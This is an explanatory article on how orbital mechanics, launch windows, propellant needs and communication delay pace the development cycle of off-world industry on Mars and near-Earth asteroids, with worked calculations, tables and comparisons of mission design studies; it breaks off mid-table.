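# How Transit Times, Launch Windows and Communication Delay Pace the Growth of Space Industry

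## What sets the time between trying something in space and trying again

Space industry means mining, manufacturing and construction beyond Earth, whether on the Moon, Mars, asteroids or in open space. Very little of it exists so far, and almost every machine now working in space was built on Earth. Changing that would take machines that dig, refine and assemble in places where nobody has done such work. New machines seldom work well at the first attempt, so engineers build a version, see how it performs, and build another. The iteration cycle is the time from starting one version to starting the next using the first one's results.

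On Earth, engineers can build and test a machine in the same building. A machine meant for Mars has to travel there, and its results have to come back before anyone can use them. Orbits determine when it can leave and roughly how long the trip takes, while the speed of light determines how long a command or picture takes to arrive. People disagree about how much these delays would slow a growing industry.

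### Orbits, delta-v and propellant

A spacecraft coasts for nearly all of an interplanetary trip. NASA's *Trajectories* points out that even on the launch pad it is already orbiting the Sun, because Earth carries it along. To reach Mars, it fires its engine briefly to stretch that orbit into an ellipse whose far end touches the orbit of Mars. It cannot fly there in a straight line because the Sun's gravity bends its path the whole way.

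Coasting uses no propellant, so engineers measure the difficulty of a trip by delta-v, the total change in speed a spacecraft must make, rather than by distance. A ship in low Earth orbit moves at about 7.8 km/s and must reach about 11.5 km/s to leave for Mars, according to Mars Society of Canada's *Rocket Physics* (2021). Departure therefore takes a delta-v of about 3.7 km/s. The ship must also slow down at Mars, though the Martian atmosphere can do much of the braking.

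A rocket gains speed by throwing propellant backwards, and the propellant it will burn later is part of the load it has to push now. For that reason the mass of the rocket grows exponentially with delta-v, as The Planetary Society's *Learn the rocket equation, part 1* (2017) explains. NASA's *Ideal Rocket Equation* gives the relation in this form:

mass ratio = e^(delta-v ÷ (specific impulse × g₀))

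The mass ratio is the ship's mass before the burn divided by its mass after it, and g₀ is standard gravity at Earth's surface, 9.81 m/s². Specific impulse, measured in seconds, is how much push an engine gets from each unit of propellant. NASA gives 350 seconds as a reasonable value for an engine that burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen. With that engine, a delta-v of 3.7 km/s requires a mass ratio of about 2.9. A ship that weighs 100 tonnes before the burn weighs 34 tonnes after it, including the engine and empty tanks as well as the cargo. Doubling the delta-v squares the ratio, so at 7.4 km/s only about 12 tonnes remain.

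A higher specific impulse reduces the same exponent. Ion engines, which use electric power to push out a thin stream of charged gas, are roughly ten times as efficient as chemical ones. At a specific impulse of 3,500 seconds, a delta-v of 3.7 km/s would use only about a tenth of the ship's mass as propellant. However, their thrust is so weak that they have to run for months or years, so saving propellant does not always save time.

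The path to Mars that usually needs the least delta-v is the Hohmann transfer, half an ellipse that touches Earth's orbit at one end and Mars's orbit at the other. *Let's Go to Mars! Calculating Launch Windows*, a school lesson from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, derives the travel time from Kepler's third law. If the distance from Earth to the Sun is 1, Mars is at 1.52, and half the length of the ellipse is the average of the two, 1.26. By Kepler's law, the square of the orbital period in years equals the cube of that number, so a full circuit takes 1.41 years, or 517 days, and the ship flies half of it in about 259 days. In that time the ship moves 180 degrees around the Sun and Mars moves 136, so Mars must be 44 degrees ahead of Earth at launch for the ship to meet it.

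The lesson treats both orbits as circles in one plane, which is only approximately true. Real minimum-energy transits usually last 180 to 360 days, according to *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, an analysis from NASA's Langley Research Center by McBrayer, Chai and Judd.

Earth and Mars align favorably for a trip about every 26 months, and the launch window is the period when a ship can make the trip within a given delta-v. A ship with more propellant can leave at a worse time or fly faster, so the window depends on how much propellant a mission can carry as well as on the planets' positions. The rocket equation determines how much more the ship needs, and NASA's *Round-Trip Mars Mission Mass Challenges* (2023) describes the energy penalty for speed as enormous.

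### Light delay

Radio and laser signals both travel at about 300,000 kilometres per second, so they take about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon. That is half the 2.7-second round trip that Scripps News' *Space Is So Big, Even Speed-Of-Light Messaging Can Seem Slow* reports for the Apollo landings. Mars is between 56 and 400 million kilometres from Earth, so a signal takes 3 to 22 minutes to get there. NASA's *Space Communications* gives a one-way delay of 4 to 24 minutes, but the distances on the same page also work out to about 3 to 22, and the delay peaks at about 22 minutes on the trajectories of McBrayer and colleagues.

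A signal between Earth and Mars takes up to 22 minutes each way, so a question and its answer take up to 44 minutes. When the Curiosity rover landed on Mars in 2012, news of each event took more than 13 minutes to reach Earth, according to ESA's *Spacecraft event time vs. Earth receive time*. Such delays make teleoperation, in which a person steers a machine while watching its camera, impractical for anything that needs a quick reaction.

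### The cycle as a sum

Put together, these delays and the ordinary labour of engineering make up the iteration cycle:

iteration cycle = design and build + wait for a window + transit + work on site + return of data or samples

| Term | Machine sent to Mars | What better design could shorten | What physics bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and build | Often years | Most of it | Little, apart from the time that fabrication and ground tests take |
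| Wait for a window | Up to 26 months | Only by having the machine ready in time, or by paying for more delta-v | The alignment of the planets |
| Transit | 180 to 360 days on minimum-energy paths | Some, with better engines or more propellant | The delta-v that the ship can afford |
| Work on site | Days to years | Much, with better instruments and more autonomy | Slow processes such as wear, and the change of seasons |
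| Return of data | 3 to 22 minutes one-way | The volume per day, not the delay | The speed of light |
| Return of samples | 300 to 600 days' wait at Mars, then 180 to 360 days' transit | Some; a laboratory on site may make the trip unnecessary | Alignment and delta-v again |

Shortening one of these terms does not always shorten the total. Earth and Mars return to the same relative position every 780 days, their synodic period, so if every version leaves for Mars at the best moment of a window, launches are a whole number of 780-day periods apart. If a machine takes 259 days to arrive, its makers have 521 days before the next launch date to run it, study the results, and design and build its successor. A team that needs 550 days misses that date and launches 1,560 days after the first launch. Cutting the work to 500 days lets the team launch 780 days sooner. Cutting it further, from 500 days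 to 50, does not bring the launch forward, because the successor still has to wait until day 780.

Waiting for samples to return lengthens the time between attempts further. NASA's example of a minimum-energy crewed mission has an 1,100-day round trip, and a capsule of rock on the same path would land well after the second launch window had closed. NASA's faster example takes 850 days, which is still 70 days too late. On either schedule, the first machine that could draw on the samples would leave 1,560 days, or more than four years, after the one that collected them.

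A programme can overlap these stages by starting version two before version one lands, and it can launch something at every window. This shortens the interval between versions. It does not shorten the interval between a result and the first machine with hardware based on it, because a version already on its way by then can take a software change but not a new drill.

### Latency and throughput

Latency is how long one shipment or message takes to arrive, and throughput is how much arrives per year. A plan by the engineer Casey Handmer, in Palladium's *Why Starship Matters* (2025), shows that throughput can be very high even when latency is long. SpaceX is developing Starship, a very large reusable rocket, to carry about 100 tonnes of cargo to Mars. Handmer imagines a launch roughly every hour for two years, mostly of tankers that refuel cargo ships in orbit, until two thousand full ships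 are waiting. They all leave in one window and land about six months later, at times one per minute. That would put some 200,000 tonnes on Mars per window if the rocket and its factory perform as he hopes, which no flight has yet shown. A machine finished the day after departure would still wait 26 months for the next fleet.

Communication links also have both a data rate and a delay. Using a laser raises the data rate but doesn't shorten the light delay. During the ten-day Artemis II flight round the Moon, the crew's spacecraft sent home more than 484 gigabytes by laser, according to NASA's *Our Moon to Mars Projects*. *Lagrange-Based Options for Relay Satellites to Eliminate Earth-Mars Communications Outages* adds availability as a separate property, because a fast, high-capacity link can still drop out when the Sun comes between Earth and Mars.

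The time between attempts therefore depends heavily on what has to travel. Cargo leaves for Mars during launch windows, takes months to arrive, and needs propellant for every kilogram. Information travels both ways in minutes on almost any day, and a new control program or the drawings for a new part weigh nothing. Samples are slowest, because they need a vehicle that can launch from Mars and a second alignment of the planets for the trip home. A team that can learn what it needs from data and respond by changing software can try again within hours or days. If it needs new hardware from Earth, it depends on launch windows that are about 780 days apart.

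### Whether the waits set a floor

On one view, these waits limit how fast off-world industry can develop, however good its designers are, because faults are found one after another as the equipment runs. A digging machine has to dig for a while before anyone learns that the dust clogs the conveyor behind it, and the conveyor has to run before anyone can find the furnace's defects. If ten versions each depend on what was learned from the last, and each needs new parts from Earth, the tenth leaves for Mars 19 years after the first, even if design takes no time. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, gave faster iteration as a reason to build on the Moon before Mars, as Schneid (2026) reported in TIME.

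The opposing view is that parallel work, autonomy and local manufacture make the waits minor. On parallel work, Handmer argues that cheap transport changes how people design. The builders of the Perseverance rover tracked the mass of its components to a tenth of a gram, and the rover took years and more than $2 billion. With a hundred tonnes to fill, he would buy ten standard machines instead of perfecting one, and send instruments from a production line to every planet at every opportunity. This would shorten design time and let engineers test many alternatives in one launch window. It helps less with faults that nobody anticipated, since ten machines with the same flaw fail together.

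Autonomy removes the light delay from routine decisions. *Integrating Human-In-The-Loop AI to Tackle Space Communication Delay Challenges*, a position paper by Mavrakis, Law and Shum, proposes but does not test having onboard AI models diagnose faults and replan tasks with the crew, without waiting for Earth. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of advanced AI, makes a more ambitious suggestion: send general-purpose laboratory equipment that a distant mind can control, so that a new experiment does not need a new spacecraft. The same page argues that a good enough reasoner needs fewer experiments, and cites general relativity, which Einstein worked out before astronomers tested it on starlight at an eclipse. That example favours the argument because general relativity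 holds everywhere, whereas the strength of the ground at a particular crater is a local fact that somebody or something has to go and measure.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably compress decades of technological development into years or months. If that applied to a machine for Mars, design time could shrink almost to nothing, and the wait for a launch window and the transit would then make up most of the time between attempts.

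Local manufacturing goes further than the other two answers because the parts a factory makes on site don't have to wait for a launch window or transit, and their designs can be sent as files. SpaceX's plan for building satellites on the Moon, as Fortune's *Pure insanity* (2026) describes it, would source most of their bulk there and ship chips and some other materials from Earth. Those imports would still depend on launch windows and transit times, but chips are light and a factory can stockpile them. The first factory is a harder problem because it has to come from Earth and go through the long cycle itself until it works.

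So the two sides disagree mainly about how many versions have to make the trip before production on site can take over. Few people have tried to calculate that number. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* calls for engineers to work through future technologies with explicit assumptions about how much AI labour is available and how fast it works, and identifies only one person who was doing this publicly, for energy production.

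## Launch windows to Mars and near-Earth asteroids, calculated from their orbits

Earth overtakes Mars about every 26 months, and the lengths of the two planets' years are enough to calculate that interval. Earth circles the Sun in 365.25 days and Mars in 687. Each day Earth covers 1/365.25 of a circle and Mars covers 1/687, so Earth gains the difference. Once it has gained a whole circle, the planets are back in the same relative position. The time this takes is the synodic period, S. For any two bodies with orbital periods P1 and P2:

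1/S = |1/P1 − 1/P2|

For Earth and Mars, the right-hand side is 0.001282 per day, which makes S 780 days. The formula does not depend on the spacecraft, so a better engine does not make the planets line up more often.

### To Mars and back

The same arithmetic that gives 259 days for a Hohmann transfer to Mars also gives the wait before the ship can return. On the way out, the ship moves 180 degrees around the Sun while Earth moves 255, so Earth is 75 degrees ahead of Mars when the ship arrives. The return trip also takes 259 days, during which Earth moves another 255 degrees. To meet Earth, the ship has to leave when Earth is 75 degrees behind Mars.

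Earth gains about 0.46 degrees a day on Mars. To go from 75 degrees ahead of Mars to 75 degrees behind, it has to gain 210 degrees, which takes about 454 days. The whole trip takes 259 + 454 + 259 = 972 days, so a machine based on the returned samples cannot launch until day 1,560.

Data come back much sooner, with up to 521 days left before the next departure. For a series of machines in which each depends on results from the last, the time between launches is

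n × S, where n is the smallest whole number for which n × S is at least the flight time plus the working time

Working time here runs from a machine's arrival to its successor's launch, and includes running the machine, studying the results, and designing and building the next one. If it is 521 days or less, n is 1. Thirty years contain 14 synodic periods, so a team that always finishes within 521 days can launch 14 successors to its first machine, while a team that regularly needs 600 days can launch only seven. Finishing in less than 521 days adds no launches, even if the work takes no time at all, but the team can use the spare days for ground tests that make each version better.

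### Why the cheapest asteroids to reach have the rarest windows

Near-Earth asteroids have orbits that bring them within 1.3 astronomical units (AU) of the Sun, where 1 AU is the average distance from Earth to the Sun. An asteroid's synodic period S depends on its orbital period P. With both in years, S = 1 ÷ |1 − 1/P|. As P approaches one year, the denominator approaches zero and S becomes very long.

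An asteroid on an almost Earth-like orbit moves at almost Earth's speed. A spacecraft from Earth therefore needs little delta-v to match speeds with it, but launch windows are many years apart because Earth and the asteroid take that long to return to the same relative position.

The table's values are for Hohmann transfers between circular orbits in the same plane as Earth's. The semi-major axis is half of an orbit's long axis, which for a circle is its radius. The last column is the sum of the two changes of speed relative to the Sun. It excludes the speed change needed to escape Earth's gravity, so it is useful for comparing targets but not for sizing a rocket.

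| Semi-major axis | Synodic period | One-way flight | From arrival to the next window | Speed changes relative to the Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 AU | 14.2 years | 190 days | 13.7 years | 0.7 km/s |
| 1.1 AU | 7.5 years | 196 days | 7.0 years | 1.4 km/s |
| 1.3 AU | 3.1 years | 225 days | 2.5 years | 3.6 km/s |
| 1.52 AU (Mars) | 2.1 years | 259 days | 1.4 years | 5.6 km/s |
| 2 AU | 1.5 years | 335 days | 0.6 years | 8.5 km/s |

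Launch windows open more often for targets farther out, but never more than once a year, which is how often Earth would line up with a target that hardly moved. Flights also take longer, so at 2 AU a team has only about 230 days between arrival and the next launch window from Earth, less than half of what it has for Mars. A near-Earth asteroid with a semi-major axis of 2 AU must have an elongated orbit to come within 1.3 AU of the Sun, so its true delta-v can differ considerably from the figure in the table. Its synodic period is the same as for a circular orbit because it depends only on the orbital periods of Earth and the asteroid.

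In *Ultra-Low Delta-v Objects and the Human Exploration of Asteroids*, Elvis, McDowell and colleagues (2011) searched 6,699 near-Earth objects for those that take the least delta-v to reach. A typical object takes about 6.65 km/s from low Earth orbit, and only 65 take less than 4.5 km/s. They estimate that choosing one of those 65 can double the payload. However, most of the 65 have synodic periods of 20 years or more.

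Asteroids with such long periods are a small part of the known population. Galache, Beeson and colleagues (2015), in *The Need for Speed in Near-Earth Asteroid Characterization*, calculated synodic periods for the 9,723 near-Earth asteroids known in March 2013. Almost 80% were under 3 years, most of the rest were between 3 and 10, and about 5% were over 10. The sample is old, and NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) gives a total of 38,893. The 2013 sample also probably undercounts asteroids with long periods. An asteroid that keeps pace with Earth on the far side of the Sun can stay hidden in the glare for decades, and Galache and colleagues point out that telescopes on Earth may not find it until it drifts out.

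### Alignment is not always enough

For an asteroid on an elongated orbit, the position along the orbit where the alignment happens also matters. Christou, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2012) studied one such asteroid, about 130 metres across with a semi-major axis of 1.32 AU, in *Physical and dynamical characterisation of low ΔV NEA (190491) 2000 FJ10*. They counted a window as open if a spacecraft could match speeds with the asteroid on arrival using a velocity change of no more than about 0.97 km/s, the amount NASA's NEAR probe used to reach the asteroid Eros.

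The windows between 2000 and 2100 fall into two groups, from 2000 to 2012 and from 2047 to 2059. Within each group, they are about three years apart, as the formula predicts. In the 35 years between the groups, Earth and the asteroid still line up about every three years, but no alignment meets the limit.

The launch windows come in groups because the asteroid orbits the Sun almost exactly twice in three years. Trips need little propellant when Earth passes the asteroid near the asteroid's closest point to the Sun, where the two orbits are close together. With a semi-major axis of 1.32 AU, the synodic period is 2.94 years, about 23 days short of three years, so each alignment happens about 23 degrees further back along Earth's orbit than the one before. After a few alignments, Earth passes the asteroid where the orbits are far apart. The alignment point takes about 46 years to move all the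 way around the orbit, which is close to the 47 years between the starts of the two groups.

A team that sent its first machine in 2000 would have had about four more windows to send improved ones. If its machines still did not work in 2012, it would have to wait until 2047 for another low-propellant trip or use more propellant to go sooner.

Christou and colleagues found that a typical trip to 2000 FJ10 takes about a year each way, with a year's wait at the asteroid, so a sample reaches Earth at about the time of the next launch window. The mission team would have to launch the next machine before anyone could study the sample.

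### Many targets, few repeat visits

A programme does not have to keep going to the same asteroid. NASA runs an automated search called the Near-Earth Object Human Space Flight Accessible Targets Study, or NHATS, which looks for round trips that a crew could make. Barbee, Abell and colleagues (2015), in *The Mission Accessibility of Near-Earth Asteroids*, give the criteria. An asteroid qualifies if at least one trajectory meets all of these:

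- departure from Earth between 2015 and 2040
- a total delta-v of at most 12 km/s, starting from an orbit 400 km up and including arrival at the asteroid, departure from it and any braking needed before re-entry
- a launch energy of at most 60 km²/s², which is the square of the speed that the ship still has after escaping Earth
- a round trip of at most 450 days, with at least 8 of them at the asteroid
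- entry into Earth's atmosphere at no more than 12 km/s

The first search, in 2010, found 666 such asteroids, according to the Spaceguard Centre's *Number of Known Accessible Near-Earth Asteroids Doubles Since 2010* (2015). By December 2022, the count had reached 4,658 (Barbee, Abell and colleagues, *Prospects for Future Human Space Flight Missions to Near-Earth Asteroids*, 2023). *Near-Earth Asteroids 2006 RH120 And 2009 BD* counted 605 as of July 2015 that a ship could visit and return from with less delta-v than a round trip to the lunar surface.

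Even if each of the 4,658 asteroids had only one launch window in 26 years, about 180 windows would open each year, or one every two days on average. A window to at least one asteroid is therefore nearly always open.

A launch window to a near-Earth asteroid is harder to use, because the asteroid must be found early enough to build a spacecraft. Barbee and colleagues note that telescopes have usually found low-delta-v asteroids on Earth-like orbits only when a launch opportunity was already imminent, because these asteroids are too faint to see until they come close. NASA is preparing an infrared space telescope, NEO Surveyor, partly to find such asteroids earlier.

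Finding an asteroid once may not be enough either, because a mission needs an accurate orbit. Astronomers get one by observing the asteroid over several approaches to Earth, which recur at the same synodic period as the launch windows. Before OSIRIS-REx, the NASA mission that brought back samples from the asteroid Bennu, astronomers had tracked Bennu by radar on three approaches and by telescope over 15 years. Galache and colleagues found that asteroids under about 140 metres are typically a hundred times fainter when they return than when they were discovered, and that fewer than 10% had orbits known well enough for a telescope to find them again easily. Astronomers had observed 1999 AO10, the target of a proposed crewed flight in 2025, for only a month, and one of them told Elvis and colleagues that he would not send the mission unless someone found the asteroid again in 2019.

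The choice of target for slower, lower-energy trajectories depends heavily on the departure date. Beolchi, Pontani and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Energy Round-Trip Trajectories to Near-Earth Objects Using Low Thrust*, examined 80 asteroids with the most Earth-like orbits. Their synodic periods range from 12 to 276 years and average 36. For departures between 2035 and 2040, with limits on trip length and on delta-v at the asteroid, the team found outward trips to 22 of the 80 and complete round trips to 11. Shifting the five-year departure period produced a different set of asteroids.

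2022 OB5, the easiest asteroid in the study to reach, has a synodic period of 276 years, but departures to it are spread fairly evenly over the whole five years. Earth gains only 1.3 degrees a year on it, so once the two are close, they stay close for years. An asteroid like this has one long season of opportunities and then a very long gap. During the season, a team could send several machines in sequence without waiting for a new alignment, which is not possible with Mars. Other asteroids in the study had only a few possible trips, within narrow periods.

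Trips that use this little propellant are slow. For the small asteroid 1991 VG, the most propellant-efficient round trip that Beolchi and colleagues found takes 1,236 days, with 251 at the asteroid. NHATS lists a trip of 386 days, with 32 at the asteroid. The delta-v at the asteroid is similar, but the slow trip needs less than a tenth of the launch energy because the spacecraft drifts away from Earth through the first or second Lagrange point (L1 or L2). At these points, about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth towards and away from the Sun respectively, the combined gravity of the Sun and Earth lets a spacecraft keep pace with Earth. A spacecraft can also wait in orbit around either point until a window opens.

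A programme that will go to any asteroid therefore has frequent launch windows, but one that must send an improved machine back to the same asteroid may wait decades. A better motor or control program is useful on almost any asteroid, so it need not wait, but a digging tool fitted to one asteroid's surface may not suit the next. The next asteroid will probably be poorly known, since astronomers had measured the size, spin and composition of fewer than 10% of those in the 2013 catalogue.

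### Two missions that missed the 2024 window

The departure dates of two recent Mars missions provide a check on the calculated launch windows. Both missions were meant to leave in 2024 but missed that window because of their rockets. They then left Earth's neighbourhood within three weeks of each other in 2026.

The first is Martian Moons eXploration (MMX), a Japanese mission to collect samples from Mars's moon Phobos. Japan's space agency, JAXA, postponed it after the first flight of its H3 rocket failed, according to Alto Adige's *Lanciata la sonda giapponese MMX verso una luna di Marte*. MMX lifted off on 20 October 2026, as ESA's *MMX lifts off to Mars’s moon Phobos* (2026) reports. It would have left at the same alignment even if the rocket had been ready several months earlier or a few months later. Launch delays to Mars come in steps of about 26 months, regardless of the size of the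 problem.

The return follows the same rule. ESA's *Mars moon lander set to launch on 19 October* (2026) gives August 2027 as MMX's expected arrival in Mars orbit. Counting a 259-day transfer and a 454-day wait from launch, the first low-energy departure for Earth comes in early October 2028. MMX will still be studying Phobos then, so it must wait another 780 days, until around 21 November 2030, and would reach Earth in early August 2031. According to Alto Adige, the mission plans to leave Mars in November 2030 and deliver the capsule in July 2031, so the dates calculated from two circular orbits and a half-ellipse match the plan to within about a month.

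The same calculation puts launch windows from Earth around December 2028, January 2031 and March 2033. MMX's sample capsule will land about six months after the January 2031 window. Any machine whose design depends on the samples would therefore leave in 2033, more than six years after MMX did.

ESCAPADE, a pair of small NASA spacecraft that will study the atmosphere and magnetic environment of Mars, left Earth outside the usual launch window. Delays to Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket made it miss its planned launch in October 2024, as *NASA's twin ESCAPADE Mars probes slingshot around Earth* (2026) recounts. It launched on 13 November 2025, when Earth and Mars were on opposite sides of the Sun. The spacecraft spent a year on a loop around L2 and flew back past Earth on 7 and 9 November 2026. Each fired its engine for nine minutes at its closest approach, raising its speed from about 10.1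 to 10.8 km/s, according to IT-Online's *Spacecraft will slingshot past Earth on the way to Mars* (2026). They should reach Mars in September 2027.

This method lets a spacecraft "launch almost anytime", as the mission's lead trajectory designer told NASA (2026), but ESCAPADE then had to wait in space until the planets were aligned before leaving for Mars. A spacecraft that stayed on the ground until November 2026 and then flew directly could have arrived at about the same time. The loop also doesn't shorten the wait after a missed departure. The Vanguard USA's *NASA's ESCAPADE probes slingshot past Earth toward Mars* (2026) reports that, according to mission leader Robert Lillis, the team would have had to wait two more years if the engines had not lit.

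The method lets more cargo leave in each window, because rockets can launch it throughout the two years between windows and it can wait in space to depart together, much as in Handmer's plan for a fleet of Starships. But it also slows learning, because engineers can no longer change the hardware after launch. ESCAPADE's design was final a year before it set off for Mars, whereas engineers could have used that year to make changes to a spacecraft launched directly in 2026.

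ESCAPADE also shows that the 521 days between arrival and the next window are an upper limit on the time available to use a mission's results. After they arrive, the two spacecraft need several months to reach their working orbits, and NASA expects science operations to begin in June 2028. The next window opens about six months later, so a team that wanted to build a successor around those measurements would almost certainly have to aim for 2031.

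### What the orbits leave out

The calculations for Mars treat both orbits as circles in one plane. Mars's real orbit is elongated, so some windows require less delta-v than others, and the time between windows varies around 780 days. Beolchi and colleagues also work in a flat plane, leaving the small tilts of their asteroids' orbits for later, more exact models. These simplifications shift dates by weeks and change delta-v figures, but the average spacing over many windows must still equal the synodic period. The width of each window and the propellant needed for a faster trip are separate questions that depend on the ship. The Moon is close enough that windows hardly limit trips to it.

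Larger omissions concern what a mission can do once it arrives. NHATS tests only accessibility by orbit, which Barbee and colleagues separate from the asteroid's physical condition, the available vehicles and budget, and the experience of the people who would run the mission. An asteroid can pass the orbital test and fail the others, often because it spins too fast. According to Elvis and colleagues, about half of asteroids between 100 and 250 metres across complete a rotation in less than two hours, some in only a few minutes. Such an asteroid may have an excellent launch window but a surface on which no machine can work safely.

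## Design studies of trip time against propellant

A ship that leaves Earth faster than a Hohmann transfer requires follows a longer ellipse. It crosses the orbit of Mars partway along that ellipse and arrives months sooner, but at a higher speed. A shorter trip therefore takes more propellant, both to leave Earth and to slow down at Mars.

To calculate how much propellant a trip needs, design studies use a Lambert solver, a program that takes two positions and a flight time and finds the orbit connecting them. They run it for many combinations of departure date and flight time, then add the speed changes needed to escape Earth and stop at Mars.

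Wooster, Braun and colleagues, in *Trajectory Options for Human Mars Missions*, calculated the delta-v needed for trips of 180 to 270 days in the eight launch windows from 2020 to 2037. Departure was the less demanding part. To leave in every window, a ship needs 3.98 km/s if it can take whatever flight time requires the least delta-v, and only 4.08 km/s if it must make the trip in 180 days every time.

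Arrival speed varies much more. With a free choice of flight time, the ship never has to enter the Martian atmosphere at more than 7.26 km/s. On a 180-day trip in the 2030 window, it arrives at 9.62 km/s and has about 76% more energy per kilogram to lose. With a heat shield built for 7.26 km/s, the ship would have to take 240 days in that window. Munk points out in *Departure Energies, Trip Times and Entry Speeds for Human Mars Missions* that in easier windows, operators can use the same ship's spare capability to arrive sooner or at a lower speed.

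Dankanich, Carr and colleagues found in a 2023 NASA assessment, *Transformational Propulsion for In-Space Fast Transits*, that one-way delta-v stays fairly flat as trips shorten to about four months, then rises about tenfold as they approach 25 days.

### A 90-day trip on a chemical rocket

*3 months transit time to Mars for human missions using SpaceX Starship* (Kingdon, 2025) argues that a crew could reach Mars in three months without a new kind of engine. Kingdon assumes a Starship that weighs 100 tonnes empty and carries a 63-tonne crew habitat and 1,500 tonnes of methane and oxygen, which tankers load in Earth orbit. SpaceX has published little about the engine's recent performance, so he estimates its specific impulse at 370 to 380 seconds from public statements and its known dimensions and pressures.

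Kingdon found two outward trips of 90 days, leaving on 30 April 2033 and 15 July 2035. Each needs a departure delta-v of about 4.6 km/s, against 3.57 km/s for a 180-day trip in 2033. The crews would return in 90 days in 2035 and 104 days in 2037. A 90-day return in 2037 would reach Earth at 14.1 km/s, which he considers dangerously fast. Because Mars's orbit is elongated, good windows for fast outward trips occur only about every 15 years. After 2035, he found no fast trip with as low a departure delta-v until April 2048.

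After leaving Earth, the ship still has about 3.5 km/s of delta-v. It needs 0.5 km/s for landing and uses the rest for a braking burn just before it enters the Martian atmosphere. On the 2035 trip, with the better engine, that burn cuts the ship's speed from 9.73 to 6.87 km/s. Drag then slows it by another 1.85 km/s and leaves it in orbit around Mars.

The rocket equation converts these figures into lost cargo capacity. The table compares two ships that each weigh 1,000 tonnes before departure and 100 tonnes empty, with a specific impulse of 380 seconds. It assumes that the 180-day ship can brake using only the atmosphere until its landing burn.

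| | 180-day trip | 90-day trip |
|---|---|---|
| Mass before departure | 1,000 t | 1,000 t |
| Mass after the departure burn | 384 t | 291 t |
| Mass after braking and landing burns | 336 t | 114 t |
| Cargo delivered | 236 t | 14 t |

Most of the loss comes from the braking burn. If the heat shield could withstand the full arrival speed, the 90-day ship would deliver about 155 tonnes instead of 14. Nobody has measured that limit. In Universe Today's *Missions to Mars with the Starship Could Only Take Three Months*, Kingdon said that Starship could make a three-month trip in any launch window, but that even SpaceX probably does not know how fast the ship can enter the Martian atmosphere and survive.

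His simulation of the 2033 arrival, after a braking burn, gives a peak heating of 330 kilowatts per square metre, compared with the about 700 that the heat-shield tiles could radiate at their maximum temperature. He calibrated the simulation on two much smaller Soviet capsules, Zond 5 and Soyuz, because SpaceX has not released heating data for Starship. He warns that this margin does not prove the ship would survive, since heat can soak into the structure and mechanical stress can loosen tiles.

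### Why another team found no feasible mission

Maiwald, Bauerfeind and colleagues (2024), in *About feasibility of SpaceX's human exploration Mars mission scenario with Starship*, worked from SpaceX's published plans and could not find a feasible crewed mission. They estimated the ship's mass part by part, often scaling up from NASA's Orion capsule where SpaceX had published nothing, and added the European Space Agency's standard margins. They put its empty mass at 204 tonnes, about twice SpaceX's figure.

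With 100 tonnes of payload, this ship's fastest trip takes 177 days in the window around the start of 2029, 122 days in 2033 and 112 days in 2035. SpaceX had aimed for 140, 90 and 80 days. In the 2033 window, this heavier ship could carry 178.7 tonnes at minimum delta-v, so making the trip in 122 days reduces its payload by 44%.

| | Kingdon | Maiwald and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of the crew ship without propellant | 163 t, including the habitat | 310 t, including 100 t of payload |
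| Propellant | 1,500 t | 1,200 t |
| Specific impulse | 370 to 380 s | 378 s |
| Delta-v available from Earth orbit | about 8.1 km/s | about 5.6 km/s |
| Outward trip in 2033 | 90 days | 122 days at best |
| Return | 90 or 104 days, with refuelling in Mars orbit | not possible by direct launch from the surface |

The two studies differ mainly in their assumptions about the ship. Their engines are nearly the same, and their trajectories seem compatible. Maiwald and colleagues give 8.67 km/s for an 80-day trip with 100 tonnes of payload, which is not far above what Kingdon budgets for 90 days. Kingdon's ship has more propellant and much less mass to push.

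For the return, Maiwald and colleagues assume the crew ship refuels on the Martian surface and flies straight to Earth. The refuelled ship has a delta-v of 6.65 km/s, which is too little for even the least demanding return. That takes 7.77 km/s, including 4.78 km/s to reach Mars orbit. If the ship weighed 100 tonnes, as SpaceX intends, it would have 8.71 km/s and could get home.

Kingdon avoids the problem by having cargo ships top up the crew ship's tanks in Mars orbit. The German team did not study this option because it was not in SpaceX's published plans and they considered docking there too unproven. Refuelling in orbit would also require at least 6,000 tonnes of propellant made on Mars for each crew that returns, five times what the direct launch would use, because one crew ship and three or four cargo ships would each need full tanks. Neither study cites a working propellant plant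 on that scale.

The orbital calculations are the most reliable part of both studies. Kingdon's 3.57 km/s for a 180-day trip in 2033 agrees with the roughly 3.6 km/s that Wooster and colleagues had calculated years before. Such calculations can also rule out proposed trips. Musk once spoke of reaching Mars in 30 days, but Maiwald and colleagues calculated that even a 100-tonne Starship with no cargo would need about 175,000 tonnes of propellant to do that. The calculations cannot establish that anyone can build the required ship. Engineers will have to finish a crewed Starship and weigh it to learn whether it weighs 163 tonnes or more than 200, and they will need test flights to find its safe entry speed at Mars.

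Making a ship lighter increases its payload far more than its speed. When the German team cut the combined mass of their ship, crew and supplies from 210 to 150 tonnes, the ship's maximum payload in 2033 rose by a third, but its fastest trip became only ten days shorter.

### The best specific impulse when power is limited

More specific impulse is not always better for an electric thruster, because a faster exhaust needs more power for the same thrust and the ship has to carry its own power supply. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Mission Analysis for Electric Propulsion* derives the best balance between propellant mass and power-supply mass. Let F be the thrust, t the time the thruster runs, c the exhaust speed, η the share of electric power that ends up in the exhaust, and α the mass of the power and propulsion system per watt.

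- The propellant used has a mass of F × t ÷ c.
- The thruster needs a power of F × c ÷ (2η), so the system that supplies it has a mass of α × F × c ÷ (2η).

A faster exhaust makes the first mass smaller and the second larger. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

c = √(2 × η × t ÷ α)

This is the characteristic speed, also known as the Stuhlinger velocity. It is the speed the power system would reach if all the useful energy it produced in time t went into accelerating its own mass. Dividing it by standard gravity gives the specific impulse.

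A system with a mass of 20 kg per kilowatt (0.02 kg per watt) and an efficiency of 60%, running for a year (31.6 million seconds), has a characteristic speed of about 44 km/s, which corresponds to a specific impulse of about 4,400 seconds. The table gives the masses needed to sustain one newton of thrust, roughly the weight of an apple, for that year.

| Specific impulse | Propellant | Power and propulsion system | Total |
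|---|---|---|---|
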